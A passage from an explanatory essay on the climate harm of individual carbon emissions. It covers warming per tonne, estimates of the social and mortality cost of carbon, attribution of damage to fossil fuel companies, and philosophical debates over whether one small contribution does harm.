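Here *T* is the warming and *E* the carbon released so far. The logarithm reflects that each added tonne of carbon strengthens the greenhouse effect by less than the one before. The last factor is the share of the eventual warming that has already occurred at the surface, which grows as the ocean takes up heat less readily. The constants are *R*, the strength of the greenhouse effect (5.3 watts per square metre); *λ*, the extra heat that the Earth sends to space per degree of warming (1); *a*, the share of emissions that stays in the air (0.45); *C*, the carbon in the air before industry (600 billion tonnes); *r*, the carbon released each year (4 billion tonnes); and *φ*, a measure of how quickly the ocean's uptake of heat slows (0.0125). These values give the following results.

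| Carbon released (billion tonnes) | Same, as CO2 | Extra heat trapped (watts per m²) | Share of warming already felt | Warming | Warming per 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,830 | 1.69 | 56% | 0.94°C | 0.51°C |
| 1,000 | 3,660 | 2.97 | 64% | 1.89°C | 0.52°C |
| 1,500 | 5,500 | 4.00 | 68% | 2.73°C | 0.50°C |
| 2,000 | 7,330 | 4.86 | 71% | 3.47°C | 0.47°C |

The fourth batch of 500 billion tonnes traps only half as much extra heat as the first, but it adds 0.74°C of warming, compared with 0.94°C for the first. The ratio in the last column barely changes. With these constants, it changes least at 677 billion tonnes of carbon, or about 2,480 billion tonnes of CO2, close to the total people have released so far.

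Real emissions have grown exponentially, and the formula then gives a ratio that changes over time. But in full climate models the line stays roughly straight up to about 2,000 billion tonnes of carbon, some 2.7 times the total so far. This is because the share of CO2 that the ocean absorbs also depends on how fast people emit.

### Where adding stops being simple

Plants and soils complicate how emissions add up. Using vegetation models, Friedlingstein and colleagues estimate that extra plant growth from CO2 stored about 3.2 billion tonnes of carbon a year in 2015–2024, but heat and drought from climate change reduced that by 0.8 billion. AAP reports that the weakening of natural sinks by climate change has caused roughly 8% of the rise in CO2 since 1960. Earlier emissions have therefore made later ones more likely to stay in the air, but so far only slightly, and the land has absorbed a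 fairly steady 23% or so of emissions for six decades. But when MacDougall and Friedlingstein included strong feedbacks from the land in their model, warming depended on how fast people emitted carbon as well as how much.

Burning coal and oil also releases particles. Soot absorbs sunlight and warms the air, but sulphate reflects sunlight, and on balance the particles cool the planet. They have offset a few tenths of a degree of warming. They fall out of the air within days or weeks, so the cooling lasts only as long as people keep polluting, and cleaner air has contributed a good deal to the faster warming of recent years. The CO2 from the same fire remains, so a coal stove can cool the planet slightly this winter and then warm it for centuries.

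Other pollutants also make the carbon budgets smaller than TCRE alone implies. At 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, it takes about 220 billion tonnes of CO2 to warm the planet by 0.1°C. Friedlingstein and colleagues use about 180 billion because they expect changes in methane, particles and other pollutants to add some warming.

A third complication is the relationship between temperature and damage. Economists usually assume that damage rises faster than warming. In DICE, William Nordhaus's model of the climate and the economy, damage rises with the square of the warming, or *kT*², where *T* is the warming and *k* is a constant. Warming from 1.0 to 1.1°C then does 0.21*k* of damage, and warming from 2.0 to 2.1°C does 0.41*k*, nearly twice as much. The harm from one tonne therefore depends on how many other tonnes people release.

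Because damage grows with the square of warming, "one tonne's share" is also ambiguous. If a single tonne had stayed in the ground, the damage would be lower by 2*kT* times the warming from that tonne. Adding this up over every tonne gives 2*kT*², twice the actual damage. Splitting the actual damage equally gives each tonne half the first figure. The larger figure is the right one for deciding whether to burn another tonne, and the smaller one is better for dividing a bill. Estimates of harm per tonne mostly use the larger figure, while some estimates of harm per person use the smaller.

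Finally, parts of the climate may have tipping points. David Armstrong McKay and colleagues (2022), in *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points*, estimated that the Greenland ice sheet would begin an irreversible collapse at about 1.5°C of warming, though possibly anywhere from 0.8 to 3.0°C. This would raise sea level by about seven metres over thousands of years. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in that range, one tonne of CO2 has about one chance in five trillion of pushing the world across it, and the emissions of 2026 together have about one chance in 110. Any tonne that did so would have that effect only because nearly all the others had been emitted too.

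### Harm per tonne

R. Daniel Bressler (2021), in *The mortality cost of carbon*, estimated how many people one more tonne of CO2 kills. He added a relation between temperature and death rates, drawn from earlier research, to DICE and compared a world with an extra tonne emitted in 2020 to one without it. The extra tonne caused 0.000226 deaths by 2100, or one death per 4,434 tonnes, about what 3.5 Americans emit in their lifetimes. At that rate, the Kazakh household's stove would cause one expected death in about 440 winters.

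Bressler's estimates vary widely. His low estimate is below zero, meaning that a tonne saves lives because fewer people die of cold, and his high estimate is three times the central one. He counted only deaths from heat and cold, so deaths from floods, failed harvests and wars would add to the total. But his main scenario has the world warming by 4.1°C by 2100, which is more than most analysts now expect. In a scenario with about 2.4°C of warming, a tonne causes roughly half as many deaths.

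Other researchers have found less harm from heat. In *Valuing the global mortality consequences of climate change* (2022), Tamma Carleton and colleagues used death records from 40 countries and allowed for people adapting as they grow richer, for instance by buying air conditioners. They valued the deaths caused by a tonne of CO2, together with the cost of adapting, at $17 if emissions are moderate and $37 if they are high. The uncertainty ranges for both estimates extend below zero. Including the deaths Bressler projects adds about $220 per tonne to DICE's estimate of the damage. Part of this gap comes from valuing lives differently, so it exaggerates the disagreement about how many people will die.

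Economists convert deaths, lost harvests and flooded houses to money so that they can compare them. The social cost of carbon is the total damage from one more tonne of CO2, found in much the same way as Bressler's figure. A modeller projects the economy and the climate for a century or more, repeats the projection with extra emissions in one year, converts the difference in damage to money, and discounts future damage to its value today. The discount rate greatly affects the result because the harm lasts so long. A loss of $1,000 a hundred years from now counts as $226 today at a rate of 1.5% a year, $138 at 2% and $52 at 3%.

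Kevin Rennert and colleagues estimated the harm at $185 per tonne of CO2 in *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* (2022). Deaths from heat and cold made up $90 of this and losses to farming $84, while energy use and sea-level rise made up the rest. The US Environmental Protection Agency adopted a similar figure, $190, in its *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023), nearly four times the $51 the government had been using. The Trump administration has since told agencies to stop relying on such estimates wherever the law allows.

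Newer estimates tend to be higher. Frances Moore and colleagues combined 1,823 published estimates with a survey of experts in *Synthesis of evidence yields high social cost of carbon* (2024). Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig got a much larger number in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (2024) by studying how the world economy responded to years when the whole planet was unusually warm. Most earlier work compared warm and cool years within single countries. Bilal and Känzig argue that worldwide warmth brings more storms and extreme heat, which comparisons within a country don't capture.

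| Estimate | Damage per tonne of CO2 | Range |
|---|---|---|
| US government, interim (2021) | $51 | $14–76, depending on the discount rate |
| Rennert and colleagues | $185 | $44–413 (5th to 95th percentile) |
| Environmental Protection Agency | $190 | $120–340, depending on the discount rate |
| Moore and colleagues | $283 | $97–369 (middle half of the estimates) |
| Bilal and Känzig | $1,056 | |

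Bilal and Känzig's figure deserves more caution than the others. It rests on a few decades of world data, in which one oil shock or financial crisis can look like an effect of temperature, and nobody knows whether damage from a warm year continues when the warmth is permanent. Studies of climate and growth can also be sensitive to data errors. In December 2025 *Nature* retracted the widely quoted *The economic commitment of climate change* (Kotz, Levermann and Wenz, 2024) after critics found that its results depended heavily on faulty data from Uzbekistan.

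Another objection to most of these figures is that economists value a life according to the income of the country where the person lives, so a death in Niger adds much less to the social cost of carbon than a death in Norway. Since warming does most of its damage in hot, poor countries, this lowers the total. Giving equal weight to every death, or more weight to losses that fall on poor people, raises it substantially.

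Most of the damage from CO2 emitted decades ago is still to come. Marshall Burke and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Climate Loss and Damage Consistent with a Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases*, estimated that a tonne of CO2 released in 1990 had caused $180 of damage by 2020 and would cause another $1,840 by 2100. Their method assumes that heat does lasting harm to economic growth, which puts their estimates at the high end. But the finding that most of the harm is still to come follows from the long life of CO2 and depends little on that assumption.

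### One litre of petrol

Burning a litre of petrol releases about 2.3 kilograms of CO2, which warms the planet by about 10⁻¹⁵ °C. By Bressler's central estimate, burning 1.9 million litres, the lifetime fuel of about 120 ordinary cars, causes one death.

The agency's $190 per tonne is about $230 in 2024 prices, so a litre does about 53 cents of damage to other people (0.0023 tonnes × $230). American drivers paid about 87 cents a litre in 2024, before the oil shock of 2026, so the damage was about 60% of the price. Rennert's range puts the damage between 12 cents and $1.15 a litre. Bilal and Känzig's figure puts it above $2.40, nearly three times what the driver paid.

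Most drivers already pay a tax on fuel. In the United States it comes to about 14 cents a litre, roughly a quarter of the central estimate of the damage. In Britain fuel duty was 53 pence a litre, or about 68 cents, which is more than that estimate. But these taxes also pay for roads, and driving causes crashes, traffic jams and local air pollution as well as warming. The figure of 2.3 kilograms per litre also leaves out emissions from drilling, refining and transport, which add roughly a fifth.

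Some driving is worth the 53 cents of damage that each litre does. A driver who pays 87 cents for a litre gets at least that much value from it, and a trip to hospital is worth many times more. As in the example of the 1,000 people, the group loses only when the benefit is less than the damage. Here, that means trips for which a litre is worth more than 87 cents to the driver but less than $1.40, the price plus the damage. A tax of 53 cents a litre would end those trips and leave the others.

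### Harm per person

In *How Harmful Are the Average American's Greenhouse Gas Emissions?* (2011), the philosopher John Nolt estimated that an average American's lifetime emissions are about one two-billionth of the world's current and near-term total. He assumed that this total would seriously harm at least four billion people over the next thousand years, or about 4% of everyone who will live in that time. Dividing four billion by two billion gives two, and, allowing for error, Nolt concluded that the average American's emissions cause the serious suffering or death of one or two future people.

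The weak point in Nolt's estimate is the figure of four billion victims. He argued that it was conservative, given what droughts, floods and rising seas could do over a millennium, but it is a judgement about a very long future, not the output of a model. If there were 400 million victims, the average American would harm a fifth of a person. Bressler's figures imply that an American's lifetime emissions cause a little under 0.3 deaths by 2100. The two results are compatible, since Nolt counted suffering as well as death and looked a thousand years ahead, but only Bressler's comes from data on how many people heat kills.

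Ronald Sandler (2011) answered Nolt in *Beware of Averages*. An average spreads the total evenly, and it does not measure what would change if one particular person emitted less. As the example of squared damage showed, an equal share of the harm can be quite different from the harm that one tonne adds, even when the science is certain. Averages also hide how unequal people's emissions are. A frequent flyer emits many times as much as a pensioner who doesn't own a car. The American average also includes emissions from the army, hospitals and steel mills, which no individual can cut by changing how they live.

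In *Climate Matters*, the philosopher John Broome (2012) used World Health Organization estimates of illness and death to calculate that the lifetime emissions of a typical person in a rich country destroy roughly six months of healthy life, added up over everyone affected. His figure is perhaps a hundred times smaller than Nolt's. Most of the difference comes from how far ahead they look and which harms they include, and much less from disagreement about the climate.

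### Harm per company

Individual fossil fuel companies contribute enough emissions to affect the results of a climate model. Attribution studies, which estimate how much of an observed harm is due to a given cause or emitter, can therefore compare the actual world with a world without one company's emissions.

In *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, Christopher Callahan and Justin Mankin (2025) estimated the economic losses linked to individual companies' emissions. They ran a simple climate model with all emissions, then again without those linked to one company. From the difference in world temperature, they estimated how much hotter the company's emissions made the five hottest days of the year in each region. They then used the past relation between extreme heat and economic growth to calculate the income lost from 1991 to 2020. They repeated the calculation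 thousands of times to capture the uncertainty at each step.

Emissions linked to Chevron, the largest investor-owned emitter, raised the world's temperature by about 0.025°C. The resulting heat very likely cost the world between $791 billion and $3.6 trillion, with a central estimate of $1.98 trillion. The figure was $1.91 trillion for ExxonMobil and $28 trillion for all 111 companies studied. Tropical regions, which emitted little, bore the heaviest losses.

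Dividing Chevron's 0.025°C by TCRE gives about 56 billion tonnes of CO2, so the losses come to roughly $35 per tonne. This is well below the social cost of carbon, as expected, because it covers only one kind of harm and stops in 2020. The temperature calculation is close to simple multiplication. The last step, from heat to economic losses, is the least certain because economists disagree about whether a heatwave slows growth for years or only delays some of it.

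Yann Quilcaille and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors*, studied 213 heatwaves that a disaster database recorded between 2000 and 2023. For each, they estimated how likely it was in today's climate and how likely it would have been in the climate of 1850–1900. Global warming made the median heatwave of 2000–2009 about 20 times more likely, and the median heatwave of 2010–2019 about 200 times more likely. A quarter of the heatwaves would have been virtually impossible without global warming. The emissions of 180 fossil fuel and cement producers account for about half of the increase in the heatwaves' intensity.

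The researchers then asked what each producer's emissions would have done alone, added to the climate of 1850–1900. Depending on the producer, they were enough to make possible between 16 and 53 heatwaves that would otherwise have been virtually impossible. Newspapers quoted these counts, which are easy to misread because they cannot be summed across producers. Even at 16 heatwaves each, 180 producers would total 2,880, and there were only 213. The same heatwave is counted for many producers, because the emissions of any one of them would have been enough to make it possible. Shares of the added heat, however, can be summed.

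Disaster databases also miss most heatwaves in Africa and much of Latin America, where few officials record them, so the 213 heatwaves in the study are mainly ones that somebody reported. This makes the study a poor guide to where heat does the most harm, but it does not affect the calculation for each heatwave.

Both studies count gross harm, without subtracting the benefits of the fuel Chevron sold, which also powered ambulances and harvesters. This omission would be a serious fault in a calculation of whether the world should have used oil at all. It matters less when the people who lost income to the heat were not the ones who benefited from the fuel. The studies also compare the real world with one in which a company's oil stayed in the ground and no competitor sold more in its place. If competitors would have replaced some of that oil, the company made less difference than the studies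 estimate.

The most disputed choice is who to hold responsible for emissions from burning fossil fuels. Callahan and Mankin count a company's operational emissions and the far larger emissions from customers burning its products. The practical argument for this is that a few dozen producers account for much of the world's CO2, while billions of people burn the fuel. The producers also chose to extract the fuel and made money from it. Critics reply that the customers chose to burn it and benefited from the heat and travel.

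Emissions can't be assigned to the seller or the buyer on physical grounds alone, because the CO2 would not exist without both. Assigning every tonne to its producer counts each tonne once, as long as drivers' or countries' emissions aren't added to the same total. The 2.3 kilograms of CO2 from a litre of petrol can appear in Chevron's account, the driver's and that of the United States. If emissions from burning fuel were split equally between seller and buyer, the $1.98 trillion attributed to Chevron would fall to a little over $1 trillion, and the driver would be responsible for about 1.2 kilograms of CO2 per litre.

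## Philosophical argument: does one small contribution do any harm?

Splitting the blame for a litre of petrol between Chevron and the driver makes sense only if burning the litre does some harm. Several philosophers doubt that it does. They accept the climate science and agree that the world's driving as a whole does great damage, but deny that any single trip adds to it.

### The Sunday drive

In *It's Not My Fault* (2005), the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong imagines driving a gas-guzzling car on a Sunday just for fun. Philosophers use the name "inefficacy objection" for the argument that climate change gives the driver no reason to stay at home:

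1. The harm of climate change gives a person a reason not to drive only if not driving would make that harm smaller.
2. If this person stays at home this Sunday, the harm of climate change will be just as great.
3. So the harm of climate change gives this person no reason to stay at home.

Anyone can argue on any day that their own small contribution does no harm. If everyone acted on this argument, together they would cause great harm, though none of them would have ignored a reason not to contribute.

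Sinnott-Armstrong doubts that one drive warms the planet even slightly. In a passage that Zach Barnett quotes in *No Free Lunch*, he argues that even if it does, warming hurts people only through storms, floods, droughts and heatwaves, and nobody can trace any of these to one drive. But nobody can trace a case of lung cancer to one cigarette either, and people who smoke fewer cigarettes still run a lower risk.

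*It's Not My Fault* argues that individuals have no obligation to avoid wasteful driving, but leaves room for the view that it is morally better not to waste petrol, and that people who regularly waste it should perhaps feel ashamed.

*Climate Change and Causal Inefficacy* (Garvey 2011) lists several everyday forms of the objection that one small contribution does no harm, such as the thought that the plane was going there anyway, or that a widescreen television hardly matters while China builds coal plants. The objection is most awkward for consequentialists, who hold that only the results of an act make it right or wrong. They want to condemn a single drive because of the results of everybody's driving, but if that drive has no results, they have no grounds for condemning it.

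Derek Parfit and Julia Nefsky reply that a person can have a reason to abstain even if abstaining would not reduce the harm. Shelly Kagan and Barnett reply that abstaining would, or at least might, reduce it.

### Wrong as one of a set

Parfit's thought experiment of the harmless torturers, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), begins with a thousand torturers who each have their own victim. Each torturer turns his victim's dial a thousand times. No single turn makes a noticeable difference, but by the end of the day the victim is in severe pain. The torturers then switch to a method in which each presses one button that turns all thousand victims' dials by one notch. The victims suffer exactly as before, but no torturer has made anybody's pain noticeably worse.

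Hardly anyone thinks the new method makes the torturers innocent. Parfit proposed that an act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong if it belongs to a group of acts that together harm people.

This approach gives the verdict most people want and requires no measurement, but it does not settle which acts belong to the set that together causes the harm. Nefsky points out in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm* that a torturer can reply that his turn made no difference, and so was not one of the acts that did the harm. Parfit tried to write rules for deciding which acts belong, but later admitted that they left out the acts he wanted to include.

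Jan Willem Wieland and Rutger van Oeveren offered a simpler rule in *Participation and Superfluity* (2020). Anyone who adds to the quantity that causes a harm takes part in causing it, so every driver who adds CO2 to the air takes part in climate change. In her 2023 paper, Nefsky responds with the example of two starving hikers and a vending machine that sells granola bars for four dollars each and gives no change. Ten dollars buys two bars, and so does eleven, so whoever puts in the eleventh dollar adds to the money that feeds the hikers without helping them. Wieland and van Oeveren also count groups that could exist but don't. Nefsky replies that, by this reasoning, nobody should walk down a quiet street, because there would be a stampede if the whole city did so at once.

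So taking part seems to matter only if one's contribution does something, which is what Sinnott-Armstrong denies.

Nefsky's own solution, developed in *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017), is that an act can help even if it makes no difference. She uses another of Parfit's examples, in which ten thousand people each have a pint of water and ten thousand men lie in a desert, in pain from thirst. Each person can pour their pint into a cart, which will take the water to the men to be shared equally. One pint gives each man only one extra drop, which seems too little for him to feel. On Nefsky's account, pouring in a pint can still help as long as the men might go on suffering partly because too few people pour. Once the cart holds all the water they need, adding another pint doesn't help.

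Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, describes a voter who sees her vote as real progress towards a Clinton victory but does not expect it to decide the election. Nefsky thinks this voter has understood something important. On this view, leaving the car at home can help to limit climate change. People may suffer worse harm partly because too few such choices are made.

The account fits how many people think about voting and recycling, but James Fanciullo argues in *What is the point of helping?* that it gives problematic results in some cases. He also argues that even if people sometimes have a reason to act when they cannot make a difference, it is not the reason Nefsky identifies. The account also gives little guidance on how strong the reason is. If the person with the pint has a thirsty child beside her, she can see what the water would do for the child. But if her pint relieves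 none of the men, it is hard to know how much her reason to help them should count against the child's need.

### One purchase in 25

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, accepts that only results matter and tries to show that a single contribution can have results. His main example is a shopper buying a chicken from a butcher who ignores individual sales. The butcher buys chickens in crates of 25 and orders another crate each time he has sold 25. The farm then raises 25 more birds in miserable conditions.

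Kagan shows that the effect of a purchase depends on the day's total, not on whether the buyer was the 25th customer. If 67 people buy a chicken, the butcher orders two crates of 25, and he would have ordered two if any one of them had stayed away. This is true even of the 50th customer, because the 51st would have taken her place.

| Chickens sold, including yours | Crates ordered | Crates ordered without your purchase | Chickens spared if you abstain |
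|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 74 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 75 | 3 | 2 | 25 |
| 76 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

A shopper who has no idea how many others will buy has a 1 in 25 chance of being part of a total that divides evenly by 25. If she is, abstaining spares 25 chickens. The expected effect of her purchase, meaning the sum of each possible effect multiplied by its probability, is therefore 1/25 × 25, or one chicken. She doesn't need to know the size of the crate, because the result is the same for crates of 144 (1/144 × 144).

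In general, if *n* people's acts do a total harm *B* and a total good *g*, and one of the acts triggers the harm, the expected value of each act is

*g*/*n* − *B*/*n*

which is negative whenever the harm is greater than the good. The formula also works for the 1,000 people who each gain 10, in the version where 15,000 of damage occurs all at once when the 700th person acts. Someone who thinks that any number of the others, from 0 to 999, is equally likely to act has one chance in 1,000 of being decisive. Her act does 15 of expected damage for a gain of 10, just as it did when each act caused 15 directly.

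The calculation depends on the shopper not knowing how many other people will buy a chicken. Kagan imagines a call from the "Friends of Chicken Consumption", who prove to her that exactly 66 others will buy one that day. She then knows that her purchase will change nothing, and Kagan accepts that consequentialists can't object to it, except on the grounds of any influence it has on others.

### Differences too small to feel

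Kagan's calculation works only if there is a threshold at which one more contribution makes a difference, and the torturers' dials don't seem to have one. The victim cannot feel a change of one notch, so no torturer seems to have even a small chance of making the pain worse. Kagan agrees that such a case would refute his view, but argues that it is impossible.

He imagines a victim wired to a machine with 1,000 switches. With no switches on, the victim says he is not in pain. If the first switch makes no difference to how he feels, he will say the same with one switch on. If the second makes no difference either, he will say the same with two, and so on up to 1,000. But with all 1,000 on, he is in agony and plainly will not say that, so at least one switch must change how he feels.

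The change from one more switch may be tiny. Asked 100 times, the victim might report mild discomfort 11 times instead of 10. Or he might notice no difference when he compares 66 switches directly with 67, but find that 67 feels different from none while 66 does not. Kagan concludes that every case of this kind contains thresholds and that the expected-value formula applies to all of them.

Nefsky replied in *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm* (2011). Barnett divides Nefsky's criticism into two parts, according to how Kagan's argument is read. If the argument is about pain itself, it has the form of a puzzle called the sorites. One grain of sand does not turn a non-heap into a heap, but enough grains do. Few people conclude that the heap begins at an exact grain, so Kagan cannot simply assume that the pain begins at an exact switch.

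If the argument is instead about the victim's answers, his answer must change at some switch. But Nefsky asks why a change in what he says must match a change in what he feels. People who feel the same on two occasions may still describe the feeling differently.

Barnett defends Kagan's conclusion without relying on a sorites series or on people's reports. He imagines 10,000 thirsty travellers on a staircase, one on each step. The canteen on step 1 holds one drop of water, the canteen on step 2 holds two, and so on, up to a full pint at the top. The traveller on step 1 suggests that everybody else move down a step while she goes to the top. Each of the others would lose one drop, and she would gain almost a pint.

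If a single drop never affects anybody's suffering, the move leaves 9,999 people suffering as much as before and greatly helps one, so total suffering must fall. But the staircase still has the same canteens and one traveller on each step, so if all the travellers feel thirst in the same way, total suffering cannot have changed. Losing a drop must therefore sometimes make somebody suffer more.

This argument is better than Kagan's because it doesn't require a sharp line between pain and no pain. It assumes only that total suffering falls when one person suffers much less and nobody suffers more. Erik Carlson, Magnus Jedenheim Edling and Jens Johansson, in *The Significance of Tiny Contributions*, show how to strengthen it, but also suggest how someone who thinks single drops are harmless might avoid its conclusion. Even if Barnett is right, his argument doesn't show how much a particular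 drop matters to a particular traveller, which has to be measured.

### Slack

Kagan's butcher is an easy case because he orders a crate for every crate he sells. Mark Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that real supply chains have spare stock and waste that absorb small changes in demand before they reach the producer.

His example is Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of each month and has always sold between 14,000 and 16,000. A neighbour burns the rest in his stove. If Richard ever sells more than 18,000 in a month, he will print 25,000 the next time. Crossing that threshold would add 5,000 shirts, so Kagan's method seems to give each customer a one in 5,000 chance of triggering the increase and an expected effect of one shirt. But a customer who has seen Richard's sales record knows that the chance is far smaller. If his sales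 follow a bell curve centred on 15,000, with 95% of months between 14,000 and 16,000, the chance that exactly 18,000 other people will buy is about one in 80 billion. The expected effect of one purchase is then about one sixteen-millionth of a shirt.

Budolfson thinks that the meat trade is similar. Shops and wholesalers always have some meat that passes its date and is made into dog food, and he argues that one shopper's choice almost certainly changes only the amount wasted. If he is right, Kagan has misjudged the probability that one purchase affects production. The objection that the shopper supports a cruel industry would also be weaker, since a purchase that doesn't change what the farm sells does not add to its income.

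He also claims that switching off the lights at home has essentially no effect on how much power stations generate. This is doubtful, because a grid stores very little energy of its own, so generation has to match use from moment to moment. Automatic controls adjust the generators as total demand changes, without needing to detect any particular household's use.

The fullest reply to Budolfson is *Counting Your Chickens* (2022), by Yoaav Isaacs, Adam Lerner and Jeffrey Sanford Russell. They start from an estimate that each extra chicken people buy leads farms to raise about 0.76 more. The estimate describes large changes in demand, which even Budolfson agrees have an effect, so the question is whether it also applies to a single purchase.

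They give two reasons for thinking that one purchase has roughly the average effect. If Americans bought an extra million chickens in a week, the average supermarket, which sells more than a thousand, would sell fewer than three more. Conditions at any one counter would therefore be almost the same for the first extra purchase as for the millionth. And if the million purchases together cause farms to raise 760,000 more chickens, it would be strange if one of them had almost no effect.

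The other reason is that nobody knows the national total well enough to be sure that it lies in a safe gap between thresholds. Isaacs and colleagues give the example of a shopper who is 95% sure that Americans will eat between 9.58 and 9.62 billion chickens in the year. They calculate that even with such precise knowledge, and however unevenly the thresholds are spaced, the expected effect of buying one chicken is at least 0.68 of a chicken.

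Slack in the supply chain, such as routine over-ordering, changes the effect of a single purchase less than it seems to. If one shop orders exactly as many chickens as it expects to sell and another always orders a thousand more, the second wastes more meat, but one more sale raises both shops' next orders by the same amount. If information about sales often failed to reach the farm, the effect of a million purchases would shrink in the same proportion as the effect of one, and a million purchases clearly do have an effect.

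This reply does not answer the T-shirt example, because Richard's customers know that his sales are nowhere near the threshold. Isaacs and colleagues accept that such cases are possible and disagree with Budolfson mainly about how common they are. Budolfson compares his cases to voting in an election where one candidate is known to be well ahead. In *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome* (2020), Barnett argues that in a competitive election with *N* voters, the chance of casting the deciding vote is often greater than 1/*N*. If the result matters equally to *N* people, a vote with that chance is worth, on average, at least as much as the result is worth to one of them.

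The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell makes a different point about buffers in a 2020 blog post, *When is inefficacy objectionable*. He thinks that where the arguments against bothering as an individual are strongest, they apply equally to the group. If it would take 3,000 new customers to change the printer Richard's output and only 500 people might buy, the 500 together will have no more effect than one of them alone. The inefficacy objection was troubling because of a gap between what each person should do and what all should do, and in this case there is no such gap.

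### If I don't, somebody else will

A driver can admit that burning a litre of petrol does harm and still argue that somebody else will burn it if she does not. This replacement argument is a claim about markets and rules, and it is sometimes true.

The claim that one person's consumption makes no difference is almost completely true when supply is fixed. Budolfson describes American ranchers who lease grazing land from the government. The government sets the number of permits, the ranchers buy them all, and each raises as many cattle as the permit allows. If fewer people eat beef, these ranchers earn less but keep the same number of cattle. A limit on emissions can have a similar effect. Where power companies need permits to emit and the number of permits is fixed, a household that saves electricity frees a permit that another company can use, unless the government cancels it.

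Elsewhere, replacement happens through prices, and it is only partial. When somebody stops buying a product, its price falls a little. Some producers cut their output in response, but some other customers buy more. Holly Lawford-Smith (2016), in *Difference-Making and Individuals' Climate-Related Obligations*, gives the example of a boycott that lowers the price enough for people who previously could not afford the product. Economists measure the two responses as elasticities, which are the percentage changes in supply and demand when the price changes by 1%. In the simplest model, leaving one unit unbought lowers total consumption by

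*s*/(*s* + *d*)

where *s* is the elasticity of supply and *d* is the size of the elasticity of demand. If supply does not respond to price, *s* is zero and the abstainer changes nothing. If producers can easily expand or shrink at the same cost, *s* is very large and abstaining removes almost the whole unit. The figure of 0.76 for chicken means that other buyers replace about a quarter of what an abstainer gives up.

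The same model applies when a seller produces one unit less. The price rises, other sellers produce more, and consumption falls by *d*/(*s* + *d*). Using similar reasoning, Peter Erickson and Michael Lazarus estimated in *Impact of the Keystone XL pipeline on global oil markets and greenhouse gas emissions* (2014) that each extra barrel of oil from the pipeline would raise world consumption by about 0.6 barrels. With the same elasticities, each barrel that drivers don't buy lowers consumption by about 0.4 barrels.

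These two fractions always add up to one, so the less the buyer's abstaining does, the more the seller's does, and they cannot both excuse themselves completely by pointing to replacement. For the driver, replacement cuts the central estimate of 53 cents of climate damage per litre to about 22 cents. That figure would be higher if oil-exporting countries cut their output to keep the price up, and the elasticities are uncertain. Replacement would remove the whole effect only if producers pumped the same amount at any price, but low prices lead companies to close old wells and cancel new ones.

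### Which type fits fossil fuels

Warming rises almost in proportion to total emissions, so each tonne of CO2 warms the planet by about as much as any other. This settles Sinnott-Armstrong's doubt about whether a single drive affects temperature, but not his doubt about whether such a tiny amount of warming hurts anybody.

Garrett Cullity (2019), in *Climate harms*, considers three ways harm might depend on emissions. It could rise smoothly, with each molecule of CO2 adding a tiny share. He rules this out because some of the harms are deaths, and there is no such thing as a two-billionth of a death. It could rise in steps, with most emissions doing nothing and a few triggering an extra storm or epidemic. Or it could go up and down unpredictably, because the weather is so sensitive to small disturbances that a single drive might cause or prevent a distant storm. In that case, bad effects would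 still be more common than good ones, since a warmer world has more dangerous weather overall.

Cullity argues that it makes no moral difference whether harm increases in small steps or in jumps, because the expected harm is the same. He calculates it by multiplying the total harm by a person's share of emissions. For a lifetime's emissions in a rich country, this comes to roughly a quarter of a death, based on figures he regards as a lower bound.

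There are also very many steps. Each frail person has some temperature at which a hot night becomes fatal, and each town has some flood height at which water comes over the wall. Nobody knows where these millions of thresholds lie. Lawford-Smith calls this "thresholds 'all the way down'". She supposes, as an example, that harm increases with every full tonne that people emit. A drive that emits 10 kilograms would then have one chance in 100 of completing a tonne. The expected climate damage is therefore the sum of what each emission adds, even though the harm occurs in steps. This makes the disagreement about how to classify climate damage matter less for CO2 than it first seemed.

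Budolfson's argument about slack does little to excuse drivers. Waste in a supply chain can stop a shopper's choice from reaching the farm, but exhaust goes straight into the atmosphere. Plants and the sea absorb about half of what people emit, but they take a share of the total rather than absorbing small amounts completely. The driver would also need to know that the world's emissions were in a safe gap, as Richard's customers know his sales record. The margin of error on a single year's fossil emissions is 1.8 billion tonnes of CO2, and heat is already killing people, so there is no reason to think that the next tonne is safe.

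In *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, Nefsky takes a more serious challenge from Budolfson. If one drive pushes the world over some level of CO2, the billions of other people burning fuel would have pushed it over almost immediately afterwards. The philosopher John Broome answered that even a tiny delay can change where a storm goes. Nefsky replies that the change is as likely to be for the better as for the worse, so the two possibilities cancel out. She allows that each drive will have made a difference if global emissions peak and start to decline exactly when the world crosses a threshold, but she thinks this very unlikely.

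The challenge is weaker than it looks, because even a short delay to a very large harm is worth something. At the 2026 rate, people release a tonne of CO2 every 0.73 milliseconds, so emitting one tonne less delays all later warming by that long. Suppose, for illustration, that climate damage rises from almost nothing to $10 trillion a year. Delaying the whole rise by 0.73 milliseconds avoids that much damage at the final rate, which is worth about $230. Emitting one tonne less in total will also keep the world slightly cooler for centuries after emissions stop. That benefit does not depend on the coincidence Nefsky describes, because with millions of thresholds there is always some chance that one lies within the last tonne.

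Nefsky also objects to what the expected-harm argument would forbid. She compares Ms Lavish, who drives an SUV everywhere, heats an indoor pool and often flies away for the weekend, with Ms Green, who lives in a tiny apartment and occasionally drives an old Camry to the woods to hike. If one of Lavish's pleasure drives emits as much as one of Green's trips and each woman enjoys hers equally, the two drives have the same expected harm and benefit. So it seems that both are wrong or both are fine, although most people would criticise only Lavish.

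Estimating the harm in dollars makes this less of a dilemma. A 160-kilometre round trip uses about 13 litres of petrol, which does about $7 of climate damage by the central estimate. A rare day in the woods may well be worth more than that to Green, and one Sunday drive may be worth it to Lavish. Lavish still does far more harm in a year because she does so many such things, and a lot of them, like driving to the shop down the street, bring her very little. Some people think Lavish also fails to do her share, but that complaint is about fairness, which expected harm does not measure.

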